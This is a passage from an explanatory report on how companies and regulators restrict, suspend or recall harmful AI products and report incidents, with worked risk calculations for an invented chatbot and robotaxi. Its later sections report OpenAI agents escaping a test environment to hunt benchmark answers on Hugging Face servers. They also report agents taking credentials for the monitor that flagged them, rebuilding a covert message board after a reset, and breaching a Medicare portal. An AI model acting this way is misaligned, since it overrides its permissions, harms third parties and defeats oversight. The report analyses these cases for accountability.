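If a patch will take too long, or nobody is sure that it works, the company has to reduce people's exposure to the fault another way. It can restrict the product, suspend it until it meets stated conditions, or withdraw it for good. Taking a product offline isn't always the safest choice, because people who lose it may switch to something more dangerous.

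### From small restrictions to a shutdown

The first full list of these measures for advanced AI models seems to be the one in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023). It has five groups, which run roughly from mildest to strongest. Applied to the two invented products, they might look like this:

| Measure | Companion chatbot | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can use it | Close the app to users under 18 | Little help, because the person at risk is a road worker |
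| Limit how much people use it | Allow 20 minutes a day | Put fewer cars on the road |
| Remove a feature | Turn off the memory of earlier conversations | Lower the top speed |
| Restrict what it is used for | Refuse to act as a therapist | Keep off freeways, or off any street with roadworks |
| Shut it down | Switch off the servers | Park the fleet |

The fifth group covers measures from taking a model off the market to destroying it, including a moratorium that lasts until an independent reviewer approves the model's return. It also includes filters and retraining, which this report calls patches.

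Some of the feature restrictions suit the companion chatbot well. The company can reduce how much of the conversation the model takes into account, or reset the session after a set number of messages. The company could make either change within days, and either should reduce the harmful agreement if it builds up over long conversations.

The measures are only roughly ordered from mild to strong. Blocking users who seem to be in crisis affects few people, but it takes the chatbot away from those who may depend on it most, at the worst moment.

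A restriction also has to keep people away from the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose model has begun to give out dangerous biological information because attackers can get around its filters. The company considers limiting the model to approved customers, but decides to shut it down completely because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

A product gets harder to shut down as more people rely on it. Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend preparing for a shutdown before launch. Contracts should tell customers that the developer may cut access, and customers with safety-critical uses need a fallback, such as an older model or a human operator. The developer also has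 to decide who can order a shutdown. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can stop the line by pulling a cord, and a chatbot company could similarly let the clinician on duty shut down the chatbot.

Later work adds thresholds that trigger particular measures. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that sort generative AI incidents into four levels of severity. They also describe a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, in which "yellow lines" call for extra safeguards and "red lines" can lead to limits on a model's release. They recommend that regulators require developers to commit to such policies in advance. The paper is about catastrophes, so a companion app that makes a hundred people depressed would never reach these thresholds. But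 the app's maker can still decide, before anything goes wrong, which findings would lead it to cap sessions and which would lead it to switch the app off.

### What the law can require

Several laws can force a company to restrict, suspend or withdraw an AI product. In California, the main authority over driverless cars is the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues their permits.

| Rule | Trigger | What can follow |
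|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The provider of a high-risk system has reason to think it breaks the Act | The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | An authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act | An order to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most |
| EU product-safety law | A serious risk that no other effective measure can remove | Withdrawal or recall |
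| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A reasonable probability that a medical device will cause serious harm or death | An order to stop distribution, then a recall |
| US road-safety regulator (NHTSA) | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety | An order to tell owners and to repair, replace or refund |
| US Consumer Product Safety Commission | A defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public | An order to stop sales and to repair, replace or refund |
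| California DMV | An imminent hazard from driverless cars | An immediate restriction or suspension |

The AI Act's definition of recall suits software better than the one in general product-safety law because it includes disabling a system that deployers already have. A provider can therefore recall a hosted service by switching it off. If deployers of a high-risk system have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority.

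Article 20 covers only high-risk systems, whose main requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 79 defines risk for AI systems in general, but an order under it depends on a breach of the Act. The companion chatbot may not be high-risk, in which case there are few rules for it to breach, mainly the ban on harmful manipulation and the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. General product-safety law would probably give an authority a firmer basis for acting against the chatbot.

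That law makes recall a last resort, but once a recall starts, the company can't play it down. The notice to consumers may not use words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or mention that nobody has reported an accident.

The FDA is unusual in naming reversibility in its recall classes:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
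- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- **Class III:** the product is not likely to harm anyone's health.

Before choosing a recall class, the FDA considers whether anyone has already been hurt, which groups are most at risk, and whether the consequences would be immediate or long-range. The type, timing and reversibility of the harm all affect its decision.

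The "or" in the definition of Class II means it can include both a product that gives many patients a temporary rash and one that, extremely rarely, kills someone. Like the EU's severity levels, the classes also have no obvious place for harm that is permanent but slight. The class doesn't determine the remedy either. A Class I recall may be a software correction that patients barely notice, and a Class III recall may remove a product from sale.

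The Consumer Product Safety Commission can consider how many defective products a company has sold, which the EU risk grid leaves out. It can also ask a court to seize an imminently dangerous product. Its powers cover a talking toy bear but not a car. Whether they cover an app alone is unsettled, because US law defines a "consumer product" as an article.

In the United States, NHTSA deals with defects in driverless cars, usually through recalls that the manufacturer starts itself, while states decide who may run a driverless service. Under its current rules, the California DMV can reduce the size of a fleet, its hours or its area, exclude a type of road, or require a person in the car. It normally has to give 30 days' written notice before suspending a permit, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company may then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days,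 but the order stays in force in the meantime. The rules leave a lot to the DMV's judgement. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, points out that they don't define "unreasonable risk", another ground for taking away a permit.

The DMV may also immediately suspend cars under an open federal recall of their driving software. A company that starts a recall promptly can therefore lose its permit, which gives companies a reason to delay recalls, much as the EU's presumption of serious risk does.

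### Expected harm while people wait

None of these laws tells a company how long it may leave a faulty product running while it prepares a patch. A simple calculation helps:

expected harm = harm rate × use × time to fix

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault in a taxi fleet injures somebody once in 2 million rides, the fleet gives 500,000 rides a week, and the patch will take six weeks:

1/2,000,000 × 500,000 × 6 = 1.5 injuries

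If the injuries are independent, the chance of at least one is about 78%. Now suppose that the company keeps its cars away from roadworks, which removes 90% of the exposure:

1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 injuries

The chance of at least one falls to about 14%.

The 90% refers to exposure to the hazard, not the share of rides. If most of the danger comes from the few trips that pass roadworks, the company can remove most of it by stopping those trips and still carry nearly all its passengers. Taking half the cars off the road at random would remove only half the danger and would also eliminate half the rides.

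The time to fix is often the least reliable of the three figures, because the first patch may fail, as Waymo's did with closed lanes. If the fix takes 26 weeks, the expected number of injuries without a restriction is 6.5. The company should therefore repeat the calculation with a pessimistic estimate of the time to fix before it decides to wait.

Each grade of severity needs its own calculation, because 1.5 broken wrists and 1.5 deaths justify different decisions. For delayed and cumulative harm, the result leaves out people who have already had the harmful conversations and will fall ill later, whatever the company does now.

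### How aviation sets a deadline

Aviation authorities use the same calculation in reverse. They start from the harm they are prepared to accept during the repair and work out how much time that allows. EASA, the EU's aviation agency, sets this out in its guidance on correcting defects (GM 21.A.3B(d)(4)). The figures are for large passenger aircraft:

| Estimated rate of catastrophic accidents from the defect | Average time allowed, in flying hours | Roughly |
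|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 million hours | 3,750 | 15 months |
| 1 in 20 million hours | 3,000 | 12 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 1 in 5 million hours | 750 | 3 months |
| 1 in 2 million hours | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 150 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 15 | Return to base |

Every row allows the same total risk per aircraft:

1,500 / 10,000,000 = 0.00015

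For comparison, EASA's target is no more than one catastrophe from technical causes per 10 million flight hours. At that rate, an aircraft that flew 60,000 hours would have a lifetime risk of 0.006, so repairing one defect may add a fortieth of that.

The table applies only after the airline has taken every interim measure it can, such as extra inspections, new instructions for pilots or limits on routes, so the rate covers only the danger that remains. The guidance allows some time partly because grounding aircraft has drawbacks for the public.

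The table limits the risk to the people on each aircraft, whatever the size of the fleet. If 1,000 aircraft all used up their allowance, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.15, so an authority also has to consider the fleet's total risk.

A taxi company can use the method with a limit of its own. Suppose it decides that a fault may cause at most 0.2 expected injuries across the fleet before the patch arrives. Without a restriction, the fault in the example causes 0.25 a week:

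0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 weeks

That is less than six days, so the company can't wait six weeks. With the restriction, the fault causes 0.025 injuries a week and the company has eight weeks, which is enough unless the patch is much delayed. A company that waits without calculating also accepts some number of injuries, without knowing how many, so choosing a limit is less callous than it may seem.

The method depends on an accurate estimate of the rate. Aviation has decades of records on how often parts fail, but an AI company may have only a few weeks of data about software it has since changed. Rates are hardest to estimate for slow and hidden faults. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition* notes that when a failure isn't immediately detectable, often the only data come from occasional checks, and advises a conservative estimate. The same advice applies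 to a chatbot if its maker learns of illnesses only when relatives complain.

### The harm of going offline

Many people who can't order a driverless taxi will ride with a human driver instead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

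Suppose that the invented fleet is equally safe apart from its fault, that an average ride is 5 miles long, and that every passenger switches to a human driver. Six weeks of suspension moves 15 million miles to human drivers:

15 × (4.06 − 1.28) = about 42 extra crashes

If 1 crash in 20 injures somebody (another invented figure), that makes 2.1 injuries. The restriction near roadworks moves far fewer miles, say 10% of them.

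| Decision | Injuries from the fault | Injuries from switching to human drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Restrict | 0.15 | 0.2 | about 0.4 |
| Suspend | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

On these figures, a full suspension would lead to more injuries than doing nothing. That result depends on the gap between Waymo and human drivers, which was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). With a 35% gap and the same human crash rate, suspension would lead to about 1.1 injuries, fewer than the 1.5 from doing nothing. Some passengers would also take a train or stay at home, which would lower the total for suspension. The restriction is the best option in every version of the calculation, which is a stronger reason to choose it than any single total.

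Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that past crash rates may also not describe the cars now on the road, because the software keeps changing. A total also doesn't show that the risk from this fault falls mainly on road workers.

Patients can lose even more when a medical device is withdrawn. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and patients could inhale the particles. It told people with sleep apnoea to stop using the machines and consult a doctor, but told people on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop without consulting one, because stopping was the greater danger for them. A company that recalls an AI medical device may likewise need different instructions for different patients. It also can't assume that doctors will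 do as well without the device as they did before they had it, because one of the colonoscopy studies found signs of lost skill.

For the companion chatbot, the loss is emotional. In February 2023 the maker of the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users wrote that their partner had turned into a stranger. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month. The app stayed online throughout, so a restriction can cause grief even when the product is not suspended or withdrawn.

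The earlier figures allow a rough comparison. Leaving the invented chatbot running for the 30 days before its patch makes about 4 of its 100,000 users depressed:

4 / 100,000 = 1/25,000

Switching it off for those 30 days would do more harm than good if the sudden loss made more than 1 user in 25,000 equally ill. That is a low threshold, and the company probably has no data showing whether the true rate exceeds it.

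When a fault in a chatbot can kill, users' strong attachment to it is mainly a reason to take it offline carefully. If attachment always justified keeping a chatbot online, a company could protect a dangerous product by making people more dependent on it, and its excuse would get stronger the longer it waited. The company can tell users what is happening and how long it will last, let them keep their old conversations, and direct them to people they can talk to. If there is time, it can shorten sessions over a week before switching the chatbot off.

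### Two decisions about driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman on a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The California DMV (2023) writes in its suspension order that this second movement may have injured her further. When DMV officials met Cruise the day after the crash, the video they saw ended at the first stop. They learned about the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

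The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. Read with the suspension order, two of them concern what the company had told officials or left out. According to Government Fleet, Cruise replied that its cars had been safer than a human benchmark over more than 5 million miles. Withholding part of a video weakens that defence, because a regulator relies on a company's own data to judge its safety record.

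The type and timing of the harm drove this decision. The injury was physical and happened within seconds, and nothing suggested that another taxi would behave differently with a person underneath it. The order doesn't discuss whether the woman would recover. The DMV had already tried a milder measure, asking Cruise to halve its fleet after an incident with a fire truck, InsideEVs reports. That would halve the number of dangerous encounters without making the remaining cars any safer.

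A suspension with no fixed end can turn into a withdrawal. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, as Hull and Welch (2023) report in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*. It never carried passengers without a driver again, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

California chose a narrower measure for Waymo when the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

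The incidents on the construction site injured nobody. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering work zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May and updated its software in June, so by November the DMV had evidence that the remedy had not worked.

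Type and timing mattered again, this time for a predicted harm, because a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed can kill a worker instantly. A death can't be reversed, which helps to explain why an authority would act before one happened, though the DMV gave recurrence as its reason. City service, which Sataua puts at more than half a million rides a week, continued, and so did freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel. This preserved most of the benefit of cars that crash less often than human drivers. But it left open how much risk the fault posed on city streets, where police also direct traffic and crews also close lanes. The fault remains at the lower speeds there, though a collision would be less severe.

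### A teddy bear and a language model

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of AI toys. One toy was Kumma, a talking bear from FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told the testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual practices in detail. FoloToy took its products off sale, and OpenAI cut off the developer's access to its models. FoloToy put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of review and testing.

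The type of harm and the users' age were decisive here. A child who lights a match can burn down a house, and the sexual content could upset or confuse a child without causing a diagnosable illness. The harm could also happen in the next conversation. Reversibility probably played little part, and nobody had reported an injured child.

A shop can stop selling a bear for two weeks without hurting anyone, but stopping sales did nothing about the bears already in children's bedrooms. OpenAI's decision potentially protected children more, because a bear that depends on a hosted model can't answer without it. A week is very little time to test a toy that has open-ended conversations, and simulated children may not ask the same questions as real ones.

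OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT is harder to classify. The company first removed the model in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and some described losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored access for paying users. It removed GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has fewer than 800 million daily users, so this group was smaller than 800,000 people, but it was still large.

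By then, families had sued OpenAI over deaths and delusions that they linked to this model. OpenAI could have argued for removing it on safety grounds, because psychological harm that develops slowly can end in irreversible harm. It instead said that most people had moved to newer models, so its stated reason didn't involve the type of harm, its timing or its reversibility. The two weeks' notice fits that explanation, because OpenAI would have had trouble justifying the delay if it believed the model was endangering lives.

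The protests of 2025 show that users' attachment to a model can lead a company to reverse its decision to remove it. OpenAI would have faced the same pressure if it had removed GPT-4o for safety reasons. The 2026 removal applied only to ChatGPT. OpenAI said it was not changing its API, which developers use to access its models, at that time, so people with some technical skill could still use GPT-4o there. But that access also depended on OpenAI, which has never published the model's weights.

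### Acting before the cause is known

A company often has to decide before it knows whether its product caused the harm. Clinical trials have a routine for this. During the COVID-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly each paused a trial after a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was responsible. According to O'Brien and colleagues, an independent board then investigated and could recommend restarting the trial, keeping it stopped, or restarting it slowly with more tests.

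Authorities must apply the European Union's product safety regulation with "due account of the precautionary principle", which allows them to act while the science is uncertain. The principle doesn't define how much suspicion justifies acting, but authorities can calculate a rough threshold.

Suppose that several users of the companion chatbot have had suicidal crises, and an investigation will take a month. If the chatbot is the cause, 10 more people will come to serious harm in that time. A suspension would prevent all 10 but seriously harm 2 others who rely on the app. Capping sessions would prevent 8 and harm only 0.5 on average. If *p* is the probability that the chatbot is the cause, the expected number of people each measure saves is:

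- Suspend: 10*p* − 2
- Restrict: 8*p* − 0.5

Restricting is better than doing nothing once *p* passes about 6%. Suspending becomes better than restricting only above 75%. If the cap prevented just 3 of the 10 cases, suspending would be better than restricting once *p* reached about 21%.

A modest suspicion justifies a restriction. A company should suspend the product before cause is proven if the harm is severe and hard to reverse, there is a plausible way for the product to cause it, and no restriction would remove most of the exposure. If people may die and the company can't estimate *p* even roughly, it should lean towards the stronger measure, since it can switch the product on again later.

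The serious objection is that a product with very many users will always look suspicious. At the American rate of about 14 suicides a year per 100,000 people, nearly 1,200 of a chatbot's 100 million users would die by suicide in an average month even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A rule that suspended a chatbot after any user's death would keep every popular one offline permanently. Careful companies would also lose customers to careless ones, leaving some users with a worse chatbot. Staff would have a reason not to look for problems if every worrying finding led to a shutdown.

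These are good arguments against acting on deaths alone, but much weaker ones against acting on evidence about the product. If chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged a user's plan, or crises double in the week after an update, the size of the user base doesn't explain it. A short suspension with a fixed review date also does less harm to a careful company than an open-ended one. A single company can't solve the problem of competitors, but a regulator can by applying the same trigger to everyone.

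### Conditions for return

The company should write down the conditions for bringing the product back on the day it takes the product offline, before it has a patch it wants to release. California requires the manufacturer to submit data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies. For Waymo, that means showing that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Potter notes that the DMV has given no timeline. The DMV has also not published a numerical threshold for reliability, so the company has to guess what is required and the public cannot check whether the cars meet it.

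The condition for return can be a number. Suppose the invented taxi used to enter 1 in 500 of the closures it met, and must now enter fewer than 1 in 5,000. By the rule of three, it would have to meet about 15,000 closures without entering any to show this with 95% confidence. The company can collect some of these with a specialist at the wheel to prevent a collision if the software fails, and many more in simulation. Simulated closures are weaker evidence because they include only those that engineers thought of.

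Someone outside the product team should approve the taxis' return to service, preferably someone outside the company if the fault could kill. The taxis can then return in stages, starting in daytime on a few roads. The company also needs a rule for when to suspend them again. For example, if one taxi enters a road closure during the first month, the company withdraws the whole fleet from those roads the same day, without first meeting to discuss whether the incident was typical.

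A chatbot whose harm takes six months to appear can't meet such a condition before it returns, because nobody can observe long-term users of a product that is switched off. Simulated conversations can show that harmful replies have become rare. The company could then reopen the chatbot to adults only, with short sessions and no memory of earlier conversations, and compare users with people on a waiting list for six months. If the users are no worse off than the people waiting, the company can lift the limits one at a time, starting with the one that users most want lifted and that seems safest to lift based on the simulations.

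## Reporting the incident and revising the classification

Once a product has harmed somebody, the company may have to tell an authority within days, often before anyone knows the cause. The deadline depends on the type, severity and reversibility of the harm. The company may also learn from the incident that its old risk rating was wrong.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it causes any of these, even indirectly:

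- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health (including mental illness, in the Commission's view),
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights,
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's draft guidance narrows the last two. A breach of rights counts only if the interference is significant and on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. Damage to property counts if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

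A disruption to infrastructure is reportable on its own only if it is irreversible. If an AI system corrupts a hospital network's patient records and nobody can reliably reconstruct them, the disruption is irreversible. If staff restore the records from a backup after a week of disruption, the provider has to report the event only if the disruption led to another harm on the list.

A near miss is not a serious incident, however bad it could have been, because the definition requires actual harm.

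### The deadlines, and when they start to matter

The AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident immediately after establishing that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. It also sets outer limits:

- **15 days** in general,
- **10 days** for a death,
- **2 days** for a widespread infringement, or for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

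A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. Under the Commission's draft, it must also be a serious incident.

The provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a causal link to the AI system. The deadline runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that is slow to inform the provider can leave it less time to report. The provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later, which it will often have to do when it has two days to decide whether a disruption is irreversible.

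In practice, it seems that nobody will have to report an incident under Article 73 before December 2027. The European Commission's 2025 notice said that the reporting rules would apply from August 2026, and the European Union's 2026 amendment did not give Article 73 a new date. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed until December 2027 or later the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

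Some providers won't have to report serious incidents even after Article 73 of the EU AI Act takes effect. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers this duty, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 73 doesn't apply to AI in cars or machinery, but the Commission must add similar duties to the machinery rules. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

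Two other EU duties already apply. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for such models. General product-safety law requires manufacturers to notify authorities without undue delay if their product causes an accident that kills someone or seriously affects their health. That could cover the companion chatbot, though "accident" does not naturally describe a depression that developed over months.

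### Four sets of deadlines

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". California's 2025 law on the most powerful models (SB 53) and the June 2025 version of the US road-safety regulator's crash-reporting order set their own deadlines.

| Event | AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | US crash order |
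|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No separate limit | No separate limit | 24 hours, if a reportable incident creates it | No separate limit |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 15 days, for certain causes | 5 days |
| Serious bodily injury | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days, for certain causes | 5 days, if someone goes to hospital |
| Serious mental illness | 15 days, under the draft guidance | 15 days | Not covered | Not covered |
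| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | Only as part of a catastrophe | Not covered |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Only if it leads to a listed harm | 5 days | Only with injury or catastrophe | Not covered |
| Breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | 15 days | Not covered | Not covered |
| Damage to property | 15 days, if serious | 15 days, if serious | 15 days, above $1 billion in one incident | Monthly, above $1,000 |

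The "certain causes" in SB 53 are loss of control over the model, stolen or altered model weights, and a catastrophe, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Of these rules, this provision comes closest to requiring reports of near misses.

Only SB 53 has a separate deadline for reporting dangers that have not yet caused harm. The other rules base their deadlines mainly on what has already happened, and none of them has a category for harm that builds up slowly. If the invented taxi breaks a worker's leg in the United States, the company has five days to report it. If the chatbot makes an American user depressed, none of the American rules in the table requires a report. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report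 each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but that figure won't show how many users became ill.

### Fixing the fault without destroying the evidence

A company that patches a chatbot within an hour of an incident may protect future users but make it impossible to find out what went wrong. Under Article 73(6) of the AI Act, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

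The wording restricts investigations, not repairs, but the European Commission's draft interprets it more broadly. Under the draft, software updates, configuration changes, overwritten data and modified logs can all count as alterations. A provider that follows the draft might hesitate to install a patch, even though Article 20 requires it to correct a non-compliant high-risk system immediately.

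The two duties conflict less than they seem to, because Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authority, not to wait for permission. The provider can send a short first report and install the patch the same afternoon. A workable order is:

1. **Stop the danger without changing the system.** Park the cars, or block access to the chatbot. Write down when anyone at the company first learned of the incident, because the deadline may run from then.
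2. **Copy everything needed to reproduce the fault.** For the chatbot, that means the model version, hidden instructions, filters, settings, stored memories and conversation logs. For the taxi, it includes sensor recordings that the car would otherwise overwrite.
3. **Send the authority a first report**, even if it is incomplete, and describe the planned change.
4. **Patch the live product and investigate on the copy.**
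5. **Send the full report and revise the risk rating.**

Stopping comes first because copying takes time. Suppose it takes six hours. In the earlier example of a taxi fault that injures 20 people a day, leaving the cars on the road during the copying would injure:

20 × 6/24 = 5 people

If the company can't block access completely, for example because some users would be in danger without the product, it should save the settings it is about to change and then restrict the product. In an emergency, it may have to protect people before it has a perfect copy. The report should then describe what it changed and when.

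The company should keep a copy of the logs where the AI system can't reach it, because investigators can't simply trust a log that the system under investigation could edit. In a 2026 breach, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The company should also limit who can read the copy, since conversation logs contain some of the most private things people write.

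### Did OpenAI owe the EU a report?

That breach is the best-known test of the EU's reporting rules so far. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a benchmark. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed the events publicly and to the AI Office.

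Lawyers disagree about whether the breach had to be reported. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Herbosch argues that this incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be.

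Some facts could support Herbosch's conclusion. OpenAI called the unreleased model the "primary driver" of the intrusion, which suggests that other models took part, and a duty could apply to any of those already on the market. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it is unlikely to include an escape.

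The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, supports reporting the incident because its commitments on serious incidents apply across a model's whole lifecycle, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. But a voluntary code can't extend the law to activities it exempts.

The law also isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. In another case, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that this fits neither of the code's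 main categories, security breaches and serious harm.

The AI Office has sought information despite the legal doubt. It judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked them how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

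Küsters is right that the gap is serious, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. A company that relied on the exemption would avoid filling in a form, but the authority would be left to learn about the incident from the victim or the press. The company can instead report voluntarily and state that it doesn't accept a legal duty to do so.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

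The government heard about the breach at least 63 days after it happened, counting from the last day of June to the first day of September. The EU rules allow at most 15 days to report a serious incident, though they didn't govern an Australian portal, and such limits run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. If OpenAI knew in June, it waited far longer than any of these limits would allow, but if it found out only in September, it could have met every deadline in the table, and the failure was in detection.

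A breach that injures nobody and damages little may also never reach a reporting threshold based on harm. Such a threshold reasonably limits what regulators have to read, but the victim should still be told. If told, the portal's operator could have closed the weakness, checked what the agent had seen and warned patients if necessary. Data-breach laws generally put the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

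Delay also destroys evidence. If a portal deletes its access logs after 60 days, an operator who hears about a June breach in September can no longer check them. A company whose AI system enters someone else's computers should therefore tell the owner the same day, whether or not it also reports the incident to the regulator.

### When to reopen a rating

After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to carry out a risk assessment. But a company that waits for a serious incident will often revise too late. Each of these events should reopen the file:

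| Event | What may now be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new group of users | The severity, and the chance that users can protect themselves | A care home offers the chatbot to residents with dementia |
| A model update | Any step in the scenario, and all earlier incident figures | The chatbot's supplier replaces the underlying model |
| A near miss | The probability of the early steps | The taxi stops half a metre from a worker |
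| A failed patch | The supposed cause, and the time needed to fix it | The taxi enters a closed road after the update |
| Evidence of delayed harm | The latency and the total probability | Long-term users do worse than people on a waiting list |

OpenAI had a near miss and a failed patch before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment. The Next Web reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents that had set up a makeshift message board and used it to reach other parts of the network, but the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. According to Küsters, OpenAI reset the message board and closed the weaknesses behind it, but a model that was still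 running rebuilt it within two days.

These alerts showed that the first step of a harm scenario, an escape from the test environment, had already happened. An assessor who had estimated the probability of that step at 1 in 1,000 should have raised it to 1, which makes the whole scenario a thousand times as likely. Even so, any alert looks decisive in hindsight, and staff who stopped a test after every alert would finish very few tests.

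Near misses are also more common than injuries. By the earlier figures, the taxi hurt nobody in 49 out of 50 cases when it entered a closed road, so a company that reopened its file only after an injury would ignore nearly all its evidence.

A company that updates its model every two weeks can't redo the full risk calculation each time. It can start with a short check of whether the update changes any step, severity grade or group of users, and do the full calculation only if it does. Someone should sign off on the short check either way, so that leaving the classification unchanged is a deliberate decision.

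### A revised rating for the companion chatbot

According to the estimates in its file, the chatbot would cause depression in 1 in 1,000 users over two years of use, and 30% of those cases would last more than six months. These estimates put the product in the high-risk category.

Suppose the company now gets the results of its waiting-list comparison. Of 4,000 applicants, it admitted 2,000 at random and asked the other 2,000 to wait six months. By then 70 of the users had developed a depression, and so had 40 of the people waiting. The difference is:

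(70 − 40) / 2,000 = 15 in 1,000

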